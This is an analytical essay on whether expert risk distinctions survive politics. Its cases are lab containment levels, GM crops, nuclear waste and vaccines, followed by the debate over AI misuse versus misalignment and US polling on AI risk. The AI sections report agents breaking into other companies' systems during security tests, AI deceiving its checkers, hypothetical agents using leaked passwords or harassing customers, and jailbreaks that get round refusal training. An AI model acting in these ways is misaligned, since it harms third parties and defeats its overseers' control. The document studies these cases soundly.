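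Another problem is that investigations take time. In 2006 Israel suspended its flu vaccination campaign after four elderly people died, and only later established how many deaths to expect in that age group anyway. By the time an investigation can correct the record, many people have heard about the deaths and may never hear the result.

### Precautions for each category

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists met the following February at Asilomar, California, to decide how the work could resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed four levels of risk, each with its own laboratory practices. Each level also includes the precautions from any lower levels.

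| Level | Kind of experiment | Main new precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that should not make an organism noticeably more dangerous | No sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
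| Moderate | Could produce an organism with significant potential to cause disease or disrupt ecosystems | Gloves, negative air pressure, host microbes that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks, showers on the way out, incinerated or filtered exhaust air |

They also wanted scientists to postpone a few experiments, including the cloning of toxin genes. They called the assignments interim and expected to move experiments up or down as evidence came in. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976 with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and later relaxed many of the requirements as fears eased. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes still use a similar scale of four biosafety levels.

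In the summer of 1976, Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory alarmed the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The council suspended recombinant DNA research at P3 and P4, but not at the lower containment levels. A panel of residents recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed in 1977. The politicians used the scientists' categories to argue about how much risk to accept. But this was only one city, and the wider controversy over laboratory work faded within a few years.

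The categories also dealt only with accidental escape, not deliberate misuse, because the organisers of the Asilomar meeting had left biological weapons off the agenda. They were little help in the later dispute over GM crops, which farmers plant in open fields.

### Messages that combine or separate issues

People often lack a distinction they need to choose a remedy. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Science of Science Communication III* (2018) describes a survey by Rachel Dryden, M. Granger Morgan and others, who asked how long smog and carbon dioxide would take to return to pre-industrial levels if people stopped emitting them. Smog clears quickly, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for hundreds of years, but respondents did not understand this difference. Someone who thinks the two clear equally fast could reasonably conclude that the world can wait until climate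 change becomes serious and then fix it, as Pittsburgh and Los Angeles did with their dirty air.

Comparing technologies seems to help people keep distinctions in use. In an early study, Morgan and his colleagues gave people a short description of carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and stores it underground, and most were lukewarm at best. In a later study, people preferred coal plants with carbon capture to those without it after studying the costs, emissions and safety of ten low-carbon technologies. But they had taken the materials home to study, which few voters would do.

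A badly chosen message can create a new division. Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project tested the argument, common in the American press, that doubts about vaccines, evolution and climate change are all symptoms of hostility to science. The researchers first surveyed about 2,300 American adults on other risks and placed them on two scales, one for concern about dangers such as pollution and guns, and the other for concern about matters such as legal marijuana and sex education. Some participants then read an opinion article that described the three kinds of doubt as stages of a mutating "anti-science virus". A control group read a news story unrelated to vaccines.

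In the control group, large majorities of both cultural groups agreed that the benefits of childhood vaccines outweighed the risks. The chance of agreeing was 84 percent among people who worried about pollution and guns but not about marijuana and sex education, and 74 percent among people with the opposite worries. The article pushed the two groups further apart. It linked vaccines to two subjects that already divided Americans, which gave readers a reason to treat vaccination as a question of which side they were on.

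The article was also openly partisan and contemptuous of people who reject evolution or doubt climate change, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of combining the issues from the effect of the insult. A polite article that made the same connection might do less harm.

Accurate corrections can fail too. At the National Academy of Sciences meeting, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan described two randomised trials in which corrective information about vaccines made people less willing to vaccinate, mainly those who already disliked vaccines. Later research on other subjects has found this kind of backfire to be uncommon, but Nyhan's advice to test a message before releasing it still makes sense.

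### Who gets to draw the line

Sociologists and political scientists have tried to explain why some experts' distinctions carry authority and others do not. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" for the ways scientists separate science from other activities to win authority or resources, or to keep outsiders from interfering. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who drew the boundary differently depending on his rivals. He stressed that science was practical and based on observation when comparing it with religion, but emphasized its theories and its pursuit of knowledge for its own sake when comparing it with engineering.

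A distinction between hazards can work similarly. Part of the dispute over the 2019 reinterpretation of high-level waste, for instance, was about who would apply the definition.

The political scientist David Guston argued around 2000 that "boundary organisations" can reduce such conflicts. They include both scientists and politicians and answer to both, so each side has a reason to keep them going. The IPCC fits this description, because scientists write its reports and governments approve the summaries line by line. A government that has approved the words "very likely" will find it harder to dismiss them later.

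Guston's examples included the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress and had a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. This balance helped it earn a reputation for neutrality, but Congress closed it in 1995 after Republicans won control. The vaccine panel that Kennedy dismissed in 2025 had also acted as an intermediary between scientists and government. Such organisations can protect a distinction only while politicians want to keep them.

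In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Pielke, the critic of event attribution, described four roles that individual experts can take. A pure scientist publishes research and takes no interest in its use, while a science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy, and an honest broker explains a wide range of options. If a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so an arbiter who can say where it is heading may be all they need. In a dispute over abortion, more facts are unlikely to produce agreement, because people want different things. Pielke objects most to advocates who claim only to be reporting the science. Nobody has shown that distinctions survive better when experts follow his advice.

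### Can more science make a dispute worse?

In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004) argues that each side can usually find sound evidence for the policy it already prefers, because nature is so complicated. He calls this an "excess of objectivity". More research gives both sides more evidence to choose from, and the argument over evidence hides the disagreement about values that started it.

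Scientific disciplines can also favour different values. In 2001 the ecologists David Quist and Ignacio Chapela reported that genes from GM maize had entered native varieties in Mexico. Wayne Parrott, who genetically engineers crops, dismissed the work because of flaws in its laboratory methods. Allison Snow, who studies how genes spread between plants, saw flaws too but thought the first half of the paper was well supported. Sarewitz suggests that geneticists tend to notice a plant's intended benefits, while ecologists tend to notice its unintended side effects.

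His third claim is that uncertainty can grow as more people with different aims become involved. For more than a decade, the Energy Department's research suggested that water seeped through the rock at Yucca Mountain at 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year, slow enough to meet safety standards. Under pressure from outside reviewers, the department dug a tunnel and found traces of fallout from nuclear weapons tests, so some water must have travelled 300 metres down in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then estimated the flow at between 1 and 30 millimetres a year. Later attempts to repeat the measurements gave inconsistent results.

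Sarewitz concludes that people should settle disputes over values through politics before they turn to science for help. He compares environmental disputes with the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where courts and officials produced a widely accepted winner in 36 days without agreeing on the true vote count. He also proposes a "quiet period" in heated controversies, when anyone who made a scientific claim in a public debate would have to declare their values and interests.

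His argument helps explain why people attack technical distinctions they might otherwise accept. World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict GM food only on scientific grounds, so opponents who care about corporate power or the future of small farms have to base their arguments on safety. Evidence that one kind of crop is safer than another then weakens their case, even if safety was never their main concern. Issues in Science and Technology's *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics* adds that using science as a proxy for such concerns tends to exclude people without scientific credentials. The EU's 2026 regulation on edited plants fits this reasoning, because it gave opponents concessions on patents and organic farming without changing the genetic test.

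The Yucca Mountain research made the dispute harder to settle, but it also showed that one estimate was probably too low. A wider range of estimates is an improvement if the narrower one was wrong.

Science also seems to have helped protect the ozone layer. Researchers identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as the main cause of the damage, and governments agreed in 1987 to limit them. Sarewitz calls this the most obvious candidate for a success story. But he points out that diplomats favoured cuts before scientists had answered the main questions, and that the chemical company DuPont had developed substitutes.

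Simon Shackley and Brian Wynne suggested in 1996 that political attention can make scientists hide uncertainty rather than add to it. An experience Sarewitz describes supports their view at least as well as his own. He served on a National Research Council panel whose draft report on climate science discussed what "uncertainty" means. Reviewers insisted that the panel remove the discussion, and the final report's title no longer included the word.

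Later climate research is harder for him to explain. He wrote that it is incoherent to expect more research to reduce uncertainty once a subject is politically controversial, and noted that the IPCC's range for how much the planet warms if carbon dioxide doubles had hardly changed in over two decades. In 2021 the panel narrowed the likely range from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, and in 2026 the National Academies reported more confidence than before in attributing several types of extreme event to climate change. Scientists therefore reduced uncertainty during a bitter dispute, but American politicians remained as divided as before.

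That outcome supports his claim that research cannot settle a conflict of values, but it does not show that research makes the conflict worse. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010), an article in Slate, observed that the American dispute had become more bitter after 20 years and $25 billion of government research. Party leaders also moved further apart during those years, which could explain the bitterness even if the research had no effect.

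### The four cases compared

The table shows what happened to the experts' main distinctions in each case.

| Case | Public opinion | Law | Expert practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops | Unclear: little sign that people ever separated traits or techniques | Merged by technique in the EU, then partly redrawn in 2026; Bt crops still separate in US pesticide law | Held |
| Nuclear waste | Unclear: surveys asked about a repository, not about classes of waste | Drawn by origin in the US from the start; slightly redrawn by content in 2019 | Held in the IAEA's classes |
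| Vaccines | Partly redrawn by party, including a 24-point gap on hepatitis B | Held so far, with the federal schedule in dispute | Held by medical associations; blurred in the CDC's statement on autism |
| Climate attribution | Mostly merged, with small differences between types of event | Untested, because no court has reached the evidence in Boulder's case | Held, with finer distinctions by 2026 |

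Distinctions survived best among experts and worst in public opinion, possibly because a distinction lasts longest where a separate procedure depends on it. Experts would notice at once if their categories disappeared, because they would not know which test to run or which precautions to take. Voters have no such problem when they treat two hazards as one. The refuge rules for Bt crops, the limits for low-level waste and the containment levels for laboratories all fit this explanation.

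StarLink maize is a clear counterexample. Its separate approval and growing rules did not save the distinction between feed and food.

A procedure can also preserve a legal distinction that most experts would like to change. European officials assessed plants by breeding technique for decades, partly because the law and the system for applying it already existed. The United States still usually classifies reprocessing waste as high-level, whatever it contains.

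Climate attribution is a different kind of exception, because scientists kept their distinctions although no law or regulator required them to. Professional habits, such as rating confidence separately for each type of event, may have helped preserve these distinctions, as a formal procedure would. The hepatitis B vaccine had its own place on the childhood schedule for decades, but a partisan gap in confidence still developed. A procedure controls what officials and doctors do, and most of the public never uses it.

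The cause could also run in the other direction, since regulators are more likely to write a procedure for a distinction that is already clear, widely accepted and easy to check, and such a distinction might have lasted without one. Ease of checking seems especially important. An inspector can see whether a laboratory has an air lock and can measure the caesium in a drum, but a farmer cannot recognise StarLink pollen in the wind. It also helped that the containment levels applied at first to a small group of trained scientists who depended on NIH grants and could lose them if they ignored the rules.

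## What separates misuse from misalignment, and do experts agree on the line?

Most definitions of misuse and misalignment depend on what a person intended or what an AI system knew, and nobody can measure either as directly as the radioactivity of a waste drum. Specialists widely agree that both dangers exist and that some cases are clear. They disagree about which criteria should settle the unclear cases, and a few would rather not distinguish the two at all.

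### From accidents to misalignment

In the late 2010s, the usual contrast was between misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when they have malicious motives. They described accidents as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Using AI to fake a video to disrupt an election is misuse, while a self-driving car crashing because it misreads the road is an accident.

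They argued that both ideas focus on the last step before the harm, and proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how AI changes people's incentives and how existing incentives affect the way people build and use AI. Suppose AI helped one country track another's nuclear submarines. The other country might strike first in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate, even though nobody had misused the AI and it had worked as intended.

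An accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Better engineering might have helped, but so might laws that penalized switching off the brake.

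*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay on an online forum, stresses that a structural perspective can apply to any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Other writers use structural risk as a category for harm that comes from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single person or system at fault.

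Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, defined the terms by who wanted the bad outcome. The outcome is misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its human creators did not, and an accident if the people in power did not want it but it happened through error. She then described a case that fits all three. Bob is deciding whether to buy an AI to plan his business strategy. It will make him prosperous, but he suspects that if everyone buys one, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, and eventually the systems use all the universe's resources to keep 21st-century businesses thriving.

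The result looks like misalignment because it reflects the AI systems' strange values, but it also sounds like misuse because Bob chose it knowingly. It may also have been an accident by the legislators and manufacturers who left the choice to people like him. Grace considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, not an odd exception.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harm by who is accountable rather than by the AI's goals. Its decision tree sorts cases by whether a unified group created the technology, whether its creators expected a major impact, whether they anticipated harm and whether they intended it. If the creators foresee harm but accept it as a side effect of profit or influence, the case is classed as "willful indifference". Misaligned systems have no separate branch and could fall under several, depending on what their creators expected.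 *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of existing classifications, separately records which entity's actions led to a risk, whether they were intentional and when in the system's life the risk arises.

In 2025 Google DeepMind adopted a distinction between misuse and misalignment that takes into account what the AI knows. The definitions in the table come from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025).

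| Area | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally has the AI cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses an AI to attack a power station |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | An AI gives answers it knows are wrong but that human checkers will accept |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing that it will | An AI running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance |
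| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact to cause harm, and changing one of them would not have prevented it | Countries rush to strike first because AI has exposed their submarines |

"Knowingly" has an unusually wide meaning here. An AI counts as knowing the reason for its behaviour if it could in principle predict that reason from something inside the system or its training, even if it could not put the reason into words. A loan program that marks down applicants from a minority group is therefore misaligned, even if it has no plan. An AI that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has only made a mistake if it had no information about the funeral.

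DeepMind's definitions also depend on what the developer wants. If a government built an AI to crush its opponents and the AI did so, the harm would be neither misuse nor misalignment, because the developer wanted it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four risk areas overlap and do not cover everything.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, classify harm more simply, by the intent of the person who deploys an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision). Harm is intentional if that person wanted it and unintentional otherwise, so harm from a badly written instruction and harm from a misaligned agent both count as unintentional. This suits their purpose, which is to trace a harmful agent to the account behind it. They place distinctive text where the agent will read it, then ask the AI company to search its logs for that text. An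 unusual string of characters is enough if the owner has nothing to hide, but a criminal might filter it out, so in that case the marker has to be part of the text's meaning. The choice of marker doesn't depend on whether the agent itself had bad aims.

### Why the remedies differ

Shah and colleagues group risks by what developers can do about them. To prevent misuse, a developer first tests whether a model can help with something like a biological attack. If it can, the developer can train it to refuse such requests, monitor how people use it and limit access to vetted customers. The developer also has to guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could often remove the refusals with further training. Police can also intercept an attack, and the threat of prison can deter one.

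Vetting customers does little about misalignment, because the harm can begin with a request from someone trustworthy. Shah and colleagues trace misalignment to training. The developer may have rewarded the wrong behaviour, or the system may have learned a goal that fitted its training but leads to harm in new situations. The main remedies are therefore to judge the system's behaviour better, including with help from other AI systems, and to train it on the kinds of situation where it might go wrong. As a second line of defence, the developer treats the AI like an untrusted employee, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

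In principle, researchers can detect misalignment by examining the system itself, but recognising misuse usually requires knowing something about the user. A request to find weaknesses in a company's network, for example, could come from an attacker or from the company's own security staff.

Reducing misalignment may even increase the risk of misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques, which aim to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle some approaches would not. They point out that a would-be dictator cannot carry out a plan with an AI that ignores him. One that reliably does what he wants is far more useful to him. Much depends on whose wishes the system follows. Training an AI to obey any user helps the dictator, but he gains nothing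 from training it to refuse harmful orders unless he controls the training.

Another author, Yum, makes a stronger version of this argument, concluding that aligning AI systems would probably make people less safe overall. The philosopher Kirk-Giannini disputes this, responding that his own proposal for designing AI agents claimed only to reduce the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment. Both positions depend on distinguishing misalignment from misuse.

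### Does the wording excuse anyone?

The AI researcher David Krueger criticized the older contrast between accident and misuse in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He argued that "accident" suggests an unforeseeable event, when the danger is obvious and developers are not taking it seriously enough. He also argued that "misuse" suggests a villain who sets out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. In his view, most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone else for a large personal benefit. He regards most existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) as structural, like climate change. He later clarified that he objected mainly to treating the two words as the only options.

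Several people replied that an accident can be somebody's fault. Rohin Shah, later first author on DeepMind's paper, noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like a way of saying that nobody in particular had done wrong. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island had assigned plenty of blame. But one commenter said that road safety specialists were abandoning the word "accident" because it seemed to excuse drivers.

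Byrnes also gave a practical reason to keep some version of the distinction. Newcomers often assume that warnings of an AI catastrophe mean somebody will cause it on purpose, and he said they could go on assuming this even after he had corrected them 25 times. Another commenter, "lc", described the same misunderstanding. Without words for the difference, a listener may conclude that keeping AI away from bad people would prevent a catastrophe.

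Krueger worried instead that people who heard about AI getting out of control would imagine either a science-fiction machine that wakes up and turns evil or a dull technical fault, unless someone also explained the incentives that lead developers to take risks. Both men were reporting impressions from conversations, not survey results. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lends Byrnes some support by describing policymakers as increasingly aware of misuse but less aware of misalignment.

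Rob Bensinger, who works on AI risk, defended the idea behind the term "accident" but not the word itself, which he thought made a catastrophe sound minor. His test is whether the developers intended the bad result. If someone builds an AI in order to become dictator and loses control of it, Bensinger would call the outcome an accident, because the would-be dictator's wishes no longer affect what happens. He also rejected "recklessness" as a replacement, since engineers who do not feel reckless would assume the warning was meant for someone else.

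By the end of the exchange, Byrnes agreed that "accident" and "misuse" were a poor pair of categories. If two countries fought a war with AI and the fighting killed everyone, he would not necessarily call either side's use of AI misuse, and the systems might have done what the generals asked. He still saw a fairly solid difference between an AI that does what its designers intended and one that does something they never wanted.

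Replacing "accident" with "misalignment" has not ended the argument about blame. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) then argued in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that such words help the company defend itself. They want investigators to start with the decisions of managers, who set the agents' goals and safeguards, instead of asking why the agents behaved as they did. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe a similar split between professions. AI safety researchers largely saw the year's incidents as alignment failures, while cybersecurity practitioners largely saw companies neglecting basic precautions.

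Both descriptions can be true of the same break-in. A zoo that leaves a gate open is responsible when a tiger escapes, but the keepers still need to know whether the tiger attacks people. Nguyen and colleagues are right that "misaligned" can distract from the operator's carelessness, but they go too far in treating an agent's actions as simply the result of human decisions, because developers can train a system without knowing how it will behave. Chocron and colleagues avoid the confusion by stating that unintentional harm may still be the operator's responsibility.

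### The case for dropping the line

In a short talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo (2024) made the more radical suggestion of abandoning the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Ngo, who had worked on the question at OpenAI, observed that the other speakers disagreed about how many types of AI risk there were, but all included these two. When AI was only a tool, a person misusing it had to direct each step, but a person misusing an agent can give it one order and leave it to work alone. From then on, the agent's behaviour may look the same as if it had chosen the goal itself.

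He argued that the technical work is also much the same:

| To prevent misalignment | To prevent misuse |
|---|---|
| Monitor what the AI does | Monitor what users ask it to do |
| Detect an AI that behaves well until it sees a chance to pursue other aims | Detect a hidden trigger that someone has planted to change its behaviour |
| Stop one AI from passing another a secret message that makes it misbehave | Stop a person from writing a prompt that makes it misbehave |

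He thought the question of who was involved mattered more for governments. People usually discuss AI-designed bioweapons as a danger from terrorists, which is a reason not to release powerful models openly. But states have built most of the worst bioweapons, and they will have AI whether or not anyone releases it. Open release might help against states by giving defenders better tools. The risk from misalignment also depends on the setting, since a rogue AI on one rented server is a different problem from one throughout a country's armed forces.

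Ngo proposed the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AI systems trying to seize power illegitimately. Outsiders often would not need to know whether humans or AI systems were in charge. He also hoped that a common framework would prevent a party split in which Democrats and Republicans worried about coalitions of different sizes.

Others have also found that misuse and misalignment share remedies. *AI-enabled coups* argues that audits, monitoring and strong information security would help against both a human coup and an AI takeover. An AI secretly loyal to one person is especially hard to classify, because it obeys that person but is misaligned from everyone else's point of view. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring and access limits for both misuse and misalignment. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that alignment training often makes a model refuse malicious users,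 so it can also help prevent misuse.

But the first step, which Ngo considers unimportant, determines whom to stop. If a person ordered the attack, the AI company can close the account and the police can make an arrest, while other customers safely keep using the model. If the model started the attack on its own during an innocent task, closing the account leaves the same model running for everyone else. The trade-off that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe is another reason to keep misuse and misalignment separate, because a developer who treated them as one problem might not notice that fixing one had made the other worse.

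Ngo's argument about bioweapons shows that misuse is too broad a category for some policies. That is a reason to divide it into misuse by terrorists and misuse by states, but not necessarily to merge it with misalignment. His replacement also covers only attempts to seize power, so it leaves out an agent that causes serious damage while trying to finish an ordinary job.

Most of the field keeps the distinction but does not treat it as strict. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), for example, lists catastrophic misuse and catastrophic misalignment separately but calls its categories "non-mutually-exclusive". Experts had been disputing the line for years before AI became an American campaign issue in 2026, so politics cannot be the only reason it is unclear.

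### Three cases

The rival definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same three cases. In the first, a criminal directs an AI model to break into a company and steal its customers' details. In the second, a user asks an agent to compare suppliers' prices, and the agent finds a price list behind a login page and uses a leaked password to get in. In the third, which comes from Chocron and colleagues, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent discovers that messages designed to make customers feel guilty work well, and it escalates until it is harassing customers.

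| Definition | Criminal's break-in | Price-list break-in | Harassing messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Accident |
| Grace | Misuse | Misalignment or accident, depending on what the AI wanted | Misalignment or accident, depending on what the AI wanted |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, perhaps with misalignment | Misalignment or mistake, depending on what the AI knew | Misalignment or mistake, depending on what the AI knew |
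| Chocron and colleagues | Intentional harm | Unintentional harm | Unintentional harm |
| Ngo | Misaligned coalition, if the theft counts as seizing power | Not covered | Not covered |

The criminal's break-in is the easiest case to classify, but the definitions do not quite agree even on this one. Suppose the developer trained the model to refuse such requests and the criminal found a prompt that got round the training. The model may have had all the information it needed to recognise a crime that its developer would not want. If so, DeepMind's definition of misalignment, read literally, also applies, alongside its definition of misuse. Bensinger's test would, oddly, make the theft an accident, because the developer did not intend it. However, he was discussing people who build an AI for their own ends, not their customers.

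Under DeepMind's definitions, the price-list case depends on what the agent knew. Using the password was a mistake if it appeared in a file labelled as the user's own login details, but misalignment if the agent had found it in a collection of stolen passwords, even though the agent wanted only the prices. Grace's definition is harder to apply, because it is unclear whether an AI that breaks in as a means to something else "wanted" the break-in.

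Even an AI's developer can find it difficult to establish what the AI knew. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises, and called the incidents closer to operational failures. Two of the three models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. The third had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. In September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, the company reclassified the incidents as misalignment. It concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, although they never pursued anything beyond the assigned exercise. Anthropic admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on a model's stated beliefs.

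In the harassment case, the manager's state of mind may matter as much as the agent's. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests borrowing the categories that lawyers use for people, which look like this when applied to the manager:

| What the manager thought about the harassment | Legal category |
|---|---|
| Wanted it to happen | Intent |
| Did not want it, but knew it would happen | Oblique intent |
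| Knew there was a chance of it | Recklessness |
| Should have known there was a chance of it | Negligence |
| Could not have been expected to know | Accident |

Legal systems define these terms somewhat differently, but they distinguish between people whom the AI definitions tend to group together. Chocron and colleagues would classify every row except the top one as unintentional harm. DeepMind's test depends on what the agent knew, so it could classify the lower rows as misalignment whether the manager was careless or blameless.

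A manager who does not want the harassment but knows it will happen is the hardest to classify. He resembles Bob, who would have preferred that AI not control the future but wanted a thriving business more. Krueger insists that a known side effect is not an accident, yet calling it misuse implies that harm was the purpose. Critch and Russell's term "willful indifference" describes this attitude well, although they applied it to the creators of a technology that harms a whole society. The remedy need not depend on the label, since a developer could train the agent to stop when customers object and a regulator could also fine the company.

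## Has AI risk become partisan, and does the public tell its kinds apart?

Specialists argue about where misuse ends and misalignment begins, but pollsters seldom ask the public about either. Most polls ask how people feel about AI in general. Republicans were more worried than Democrats about AI until about 2023, and the two parties were equally worried by 2025. By September 2026 Democrats were much more worried on some questions, although the parties still agreed on others.

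### How Democrats became the more worried party

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults. The Republican share fell 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50 percent. *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (Tech Brew, 2025) reports that Republicans had earlier led Democrats in concern by about 15 points.

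Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50 percent a year before. This steady total reveals little about opinion within each party, and the parties had moved in opposite directions between 2023 and 2025.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys, one of 1,330 adults in February and March and one of 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part in both. In the first survey, 45 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next 10 years. In the second, 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans did, and with samples of this size, a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. Age made more difference than party. In the second survey, 47 percent of adults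 under 30 expected a negative impact, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 or over.

Polls in September 2026 found much wider partisan gaps. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A few days later, AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research organisation, surveyed 2,140 adults and found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). When YouGov (2026) asked much the same question in early May, 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans said "too fast", a gap of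 9 points. At the end of May, YouGov found a gap of 5 points.

### Why the polls disagree

A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey seems to contradict the September polls. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society. Almost equal shares of Democrats and Republicans chose one of the two strongest answers, and the researchers called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue". They published the results in June 2026 but collected the answers in October 2025.

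| Survey | Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | Very or extremely risky for society | 49 | 47 | 2 |
| YouGov, early May 2026 | AI is moving too fast | 77 | 68 | 9 |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Negative impact on the United States | 41 | 36 | 5 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | Risks are very serious | 53 | 29 | 24 |
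| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76 | 54 | 22 |

Timing probably explains part of the difference. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026. The share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. This left a gap of 17 points. The figures are broken down by ideology, not party, and two readings three years apart cannot show when the change happened.

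In September 2026, voters also had a cue from political and business leaders that they had lacked a year earlier. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that AI company leaders were calling for a slowdown and that President Trump had pushed back because he feared losing ground to China. So a Republican who says AI is developing too fast is now disagreeing with the president.

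Question wording also affects the results. The Pew and Annenberg questions ask people to weigh harms against benefits, so someone who fears AI but hopes it will cure diseases may choose the middle answer. YouGov's figure includes only people who called the risks "very serious", so it leaves out any Republicans who considered them serious but not very serious. A question about pace is also partly about policy, because answering "too fast" suggests that AI should be slowed down.

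The partisan gap in Annenberg's polling did not grow between winter and summer. Either the parties moved apart quickly in late summer, or questions about seriousness and speed show a difference that broader questions miss, or both. The simplest check would be for the Wisconsin team to repeat its question.

### What the government should do

Democrats and Republicans were already far apart on regulation when they still gave similar answers about AI's likely impact. In Annenberg's first survey, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the second, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought so. The gap was 24 points in the first survey, about three times the gap on AI's impact, and 22 points in the second, about four times the gap on impact. Still, most Republicans wanted more regulation, even though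 their own party controlled the government.

Whether Republicans and Democrats agree on AI regulation depends largely on its purpose. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The shares were similar in both parties. Republicans were more likely to give high priority to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm.

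Americans' confidence in the government to regulate AI appears to depend on whether their party holds the White House. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares surveys from 2024, under President Biden, and February 2026, under President Trump. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively fell from 70 to 61 percent, while the same share among Democrats rose from 54 to 74 percent. In March 2025, Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union to regulate AI (54 percent) than their own country (36 percent).

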